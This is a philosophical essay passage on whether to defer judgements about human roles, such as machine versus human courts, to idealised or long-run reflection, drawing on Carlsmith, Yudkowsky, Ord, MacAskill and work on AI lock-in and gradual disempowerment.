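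Anti-realists therefore face a dilemma. If they rely on actual desires, they get plainly wrong answers, as when someone wants to drink a glass of bleach because they think it is water. If they rely on idealised desires, they get better answers, but Enoch thinks only realists can give the obvious reason for idealising. He makes an exception for anti-realists who admit they are revising the ordinary idea of value.

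Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information lets people see what they are choosing between. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester might have them clean their palate between flavours and make sure they are equally hungry each time. The tester can do this without believing that one flavour is the right favourite. Enoch rejected this reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The dispute continues, and *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) mentions philosophers who think an account of welfare doesn't need idealisation.

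Sobel's reply works well for some disagreements about roles. Someone who dreads dying in a machine hospice may be wrong about what it would be like, and a few days there might change their mind. But people who object to the machine courts on defendants' behalf may already know exactly what the courts are like. More information about the courts may not help them decide what defendants are owed.

### Choosing among idealisations

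*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of them would value, which had roughly been Carlsmith's best guess about metaethics. He lists eight mistakes that idealisation is supposed to correct, but thinks only one is a straightforward mistake about how to get what one wants. In that case, a man wants his puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is a robot that feels nothing. In another of the eight, a woman is passionate about a cause because she wants to impress a friend. To correct her, the idealisation has to determine which of her feelings should count.

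Carlsmith also doubts that a fully informed version of himself would be recognisable. He imagines "galaxy Joe", who has a brain the size of a galaxy and wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that bounce light in complicated patterns. Galaxy Joe can explain their appeal only by vaguely comparing them to abstract jazz. Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe says that choosing it would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious, or he may have lost touch with everything Carlsmith cares about, and Carlsmith doubts that anything determines which is true.

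Smaller changes raise the same problem. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist may call this brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. Living under machine courts for ten years could change a person in a similar way. That person may well end up approving of the courts if ideal reflection includes those ten years, and may go on objecting if it doesn't, so someone has to decide whether to include them.

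Carlsmith looks for something that could settle this decision for us. The facts aren't enough, because people with full information would still have to decide how much weight to give to simplicity or to intuition, and which rules a debate between copies of themselves should follow. A person's present attitudes might settle it, but they often conflict and can be mistaken. Someone who learns that their favourite method would make them abandon a value they cherish can reasonably take this as a reason to distrust the method.

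The person's idealised attitudes can't settle this either, because we would first need to know which idealisation to use. It also isn't enough that people would approve of a procedure after going through it. Brainwashing could make someone care only about paperclips and be grateful for the change. Adding more reflection doesn't solve the problem. If Carlsmith had ten copies of himself think about a question for a thousand years, he would still wonder why he shouldn't use a hundred copies or a billion years.

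Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are advisors, and that people have to choose which of them to trust. A friend of his was upset that his ideal self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could refuse to follow such a self. Some choices are still worse than others. None of Carlsmith's plausible idealised selves would want to spend their resources on eating bricks, so he can safely call that a mistake.

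Judgements about roles may follow the same pattern. Almost any reasonable procedure would lead people to reject courts that convict at random, but procedures are much more likely to give different answers about very accurate courts that have no human judges. Deferring to idealised values may therefore work best on questions that people can already answer.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests idealising in small steps that people already have reason to trust. People could first remove threats of extinction and the most destructive conflicts, then let those living in that better position choose the next step. The commenter admits that this approach stops helping after a few steps, and that even the early steps involve value judgements.

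### Extrapolating everyone's values

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied the idea to humanity as a whole to find a goal for an extremely powerful AI. One commenter on crazy88's post compares telling such a system to do good with telling a chess program to make good moves. The program can't use the instruction until someone defines a good move in terms it can calculate.

Yudkowsky proposes that the AI should work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where their extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, describes a system that would act on whatever most existing humans would predictably want under such conditions. For example, nearly all of them might want not to be turned into paperclips. A LessWrong page describes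 a related theory of what "right" means, in which asking what is right means asking what this kind of extrapolation would produce.

An AI following Yudkowsky's proposal would replace human judges only if most people's extrapolated wishes supported doing so. Because the AI would consult existing people, the values of people who later live under machine courts would count only if existing people, on reflection, wanted them to. The proposal therefore builds in one answer to whose values should be used to judge the future.

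In a later essay, Carlsmith argues that nobody has defended the assumption that human values would converge on reflection, and that the assumption is suspiciously convenient. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians care about reducing suffering. They often think alike and belong to the same online communities. But if each group could pursue its principles without limit, Carlsmith thinks the classical utilitarians would seek endless bliss and the negative utilitarians would seek nothingness. Defenders and critics of machine courts may likewise agree about bribed judges and forced confessions, then disagree more as they make their principles more consistent.

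*Coherent extrapolated dreaming*, a critical post by crazy88 on the AI Alignment Forum, asks what the extrapolation should start from, how it should proceed, and on what basis anyone would decide. It considers one answer, based on an idea of Bostrom's, in which a computer would simulate several versions of a person, developing from different times and along different paths, and some of them would form a parliament that votes and makes trades. No one would have to live every life, so the problems with amnesia disappear. But someone still has to choose the members. If most of the paths ended in madness, a random selection would produce a parliament of mad people.

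### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes leaving the question to real people. He hopes humanity will first make itself safe from destruction, then take a long time to work out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. He calls this period the Long Reflection. Most people could get on with their lives while it lasted.

Ord's proposal doesn't require anyone to specify the whole procedure in advance, but what happens during the reflection could change its result. If courts switched to machines in the first decade, people considering the question a century later would have grown up with machine courts, whereas if the switch were forbidden until the reflection ended, they would have grown up with human ones. There may be no neutral way to wait, because in either case people would tend to see the courts they grew up with as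 normal.

Hanson objected in a 2021 blog post that preventing irreversible changes everywhere would take something like a world government, and he worried about the lasting harm such a government could do. Ord's supporters could answer that people need to prevent only a few drastic changes. But they would have to say which changes those are, and whether letting machines decide every criminal verdict is one of them.

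Will MacAskill took up the problem again in 2025 in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly co-written with Fin Moorhouse. They argue that the best futures are a small target, because a single moral mistake could make even a rich, free and happy society lose most of the value it could have had. In one of the essays, *Convergence and Compromise*, they doubt that most people would both discover the right values and want to act on them. They are more hopeful about bargaining. If only some people had the right values, those people could trade with others who wanted different things, provided that power was not too concentrated and nobody gained by making threats.

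Bargaining could help resolve disagreements about roles. One region could keep human juries and another could use machines, with people free to move between them. This would satisfy people who want juries for their own community, but not those who think every defendant everywhere is owed a human judge. One could also challenge the argument that the target is small. If a future gains little more value once everyone in it is doing well, a mistake about who gives verdicts might make it only slightly worse. People would also have to use the values they have to judge whether value levels off in this way.

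### Who does the reflecting

Deferring also runs into a circle that is particular to questions about roles.

1. It is uncertain which important decisions should belong to people.
2. Someone who defers lets human reflection settle this.
3. Deciding who should make important decisions is itself an important decision.
4. So anyone who defers has already given people one of the roles in question.

Leaving the question to later reflection assumes that people should have a role in that reflection, and a sceptic can ask why this intuition about roles deserves more trust than the rest. The position is less circular than it looks, because it does not commit anyone to human jurors or nurses. People can keep the decision about who should judge crimes without keeping the judging itself, just as a parliament can decide to let aircraft land themselves.

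A realist might defend people's role in this reflection as a means of getting the answer right. That defence depends on people's competence, so it fails if machines become better at moral reasoning. But it would be hard to know whether they had. A machine's criminal verdicts can be checked against later confessions or DNA evidence, but there is no such test for the claim that defendants are owed a human judge. People would have to assess the machine's moral reasoning using the judgements they already have. This supports keeping people involved for now, although it doesn't show that they reason well.

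For an anti-realist who thinks the right answer depends on what people would endorse, machines can't replace people as the source of the answer, but they might still do the thinking. Yudkowsky's AI would predict what people would conclude after centuries of debate, without the debate taking place.

Suppose a machine could predict exactly how a given jury would decide a case, and announced the verdict before the jurors met. Some readers will think this only spares the defendant a long wait. Others will think the prediction can't replace the trial, because the defendant is owed the attention of actual people. Readers who hold the second view have a similar reason to want actual people to reflect on the future, even if an AI could predict their conclusion perfectly. So the disagreement about the courts leads to a disagreement about how to leave the question to later reflection, and neither side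 can treat the choice of procedure as neutral.

The two sides could use both procedures and compare the results. If actual debate and machine prediction led to the same conclusion about juries, nobody would need to decide which of them had authority. This would work only if the people debating didn't know the prediction, since knowing it could influence their conclusion.

### How much AI systems could do

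AI systems could do some of the reflecting without having the final say. They could look for arguments nobody has noticed, point out where someone's judgements conflict, or collect evidence about how defendants experience different courts. People could check this work as long as they could follow it, but they couldn't check galaxy Joe's conclusions, so their approval of them would be little more than a formality.

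An AI could also persuade people without giving them good reasons. Carlsmith discusses the suggestion that persuasion is less legitimate if it would have worked whatever its content. To apply this test to the courts, researchers could have the same system argue for human verdicts to one group and for machine verdicts to a similar group. If each group came to believe what it had heard, we would learn that the system was persuasive, but little about the courts. Carlsmith points out that the test isn't sufficient, because some messages may mislead people through their content. It may also be too strict, since people become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few would call that brainwashing.

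AI could also reduce the range of views that people reflect on. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu, He and colleagues describe a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn from what those users write. In records of real conversations with GPT models, they found sudden and lasting drops in diversity after new versions came out. These drops fit their hypothesis, but changes in who used the models, or what for, might also explain them. If the loop is real, asking AI systems for help with the question of roles could entrench present opinions before anyone has examined them.

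### Avoiding lock-in in both directions

Meanwhile, people have to decide what to do with a judgement they are unsure of. A permanent constitutional ban on machine verdicts would be a mistake they could not correct if the judgement were wrong, as would an irrevocable transfer of the courts to machines if it were right. MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that permanent arrangements of this kind could become possible this century. In the past, rulers died and their officials could change sides, but AI systems might enforce a set of rules indefinitely.

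Some invented figures show what people could gain by keeping the decision reversible. Let the value of keeping human courts forever be 0. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that machine courts are better, which would be worth 10, and a 30 per cent chance that they lack something important, which would make them worth −20. Handing over the courts permanently then has an expected value of

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

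Suppose people could instead try machine courts and keep the ability to go back, at a cost of 1. After a trial period short enough to ignore in the calculation, they decide which courts to keep, and they have a probability q of deciding correctly. The expected value is

0.7 × 10q − 0.3 × 20(1 − q) − 1 = 13q − 7

This is 6 if people always decide correctly, 3.4 if they are right 80 per cent of the time, and −0.5 if they are only guessing. With these figures, keeping the ability to go back is better than a permanent handover only if q is above about 0.62. So the case for reversibility depends partly on how well people will judge later. It is weaker if living with the machines gradually destroys their ability to compare the two.

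Some evidence suggests that people can lose a skill quickly. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres in Poland where doctors had begun to use AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations carried out without AI, doctors found at least one growth of a type that can become cancerous 28.4 per cent of the time before the centres introduced it, and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients might explain some of the fall. But these doctors were experienced and still did some examinations unaided, whereas nobody in the courts of the example has ever heard a case.

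Institutions can decay too. A country that stops appointing junior judges will eventually have no senior ones to train their successors. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. If AI replaced both, institutions could stop responding to people without anyone deciding to hand over power. This is an argument about incentives, not an observed result. If it is right, a country could still have trained judges but no longer be able to put them back in charge.

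A ban on machine courts would normally be easier to undo than a long dependence on them, because a legislature can repeal a ban in a day, while training a new generation of judges takes years. Someone who opposes lock-in in either direction therefore has reason to take more precautions when handing over a role than when keeping it, even if they have no opinion about which arrangement is better. Anthropic is similarly cautious in the constitution it published for its Claude AI models in January 2026, where it says it wants to avoid, for now, giving AI systems high-stakes power that people could not take back. This is one company's intention, and other companies and governments may not share it.

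Waiting does irreversible harm too. If human courts convict 1,000 innocent people a year and machine courts would convict 100, then a country that reflects for 50 years before switching convicts 45,000 more innocent people, who can't get back the years they lose, whatever the country finally decides.

A country could reduce the number of extra wrongful convictions by switching most cases to machines and leaving one in twenty to people. With the same error rates, there would be 45 a year instead of 900. But the country would have to choose which defendants take the risk. If it let them volunteer, guilty defendants might prefer the human courts, which are more likely to acquit them by mistake. It would be safer for people to rehear some of the machines' cases, with the power to overturn a conviction but not to impose one. This would keep people's skills in use and leave no innocent defendant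 worse off.

All of this assumes that later people will be able to choose. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, doubts that any generation has really chosen the future. Nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that slavery would become common. He thinks this will continue as long as there is strong competition or a lot of random drift, though he allows that some groups, such as the early Christians, have had a lasting influence. If he is right and people leave the question of machine courts to their successors, the cheapest kind of court may prevail without anyone having chosen it.

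Garfinkel says humanity may have a rare opportunity to take control by coordinating and then locking some things in. He notes that missing it would be bad only if the generation with the opportunity would choose a better future than the one that would otherwise come about. One commenter replies that people can lose the potential to control their future even if they have never actually controlled it. Training some judges and keeping full trial records would preserve part of that potential, but a later generation could use it only if competition allowed it to pay for slower and more expensive courts.
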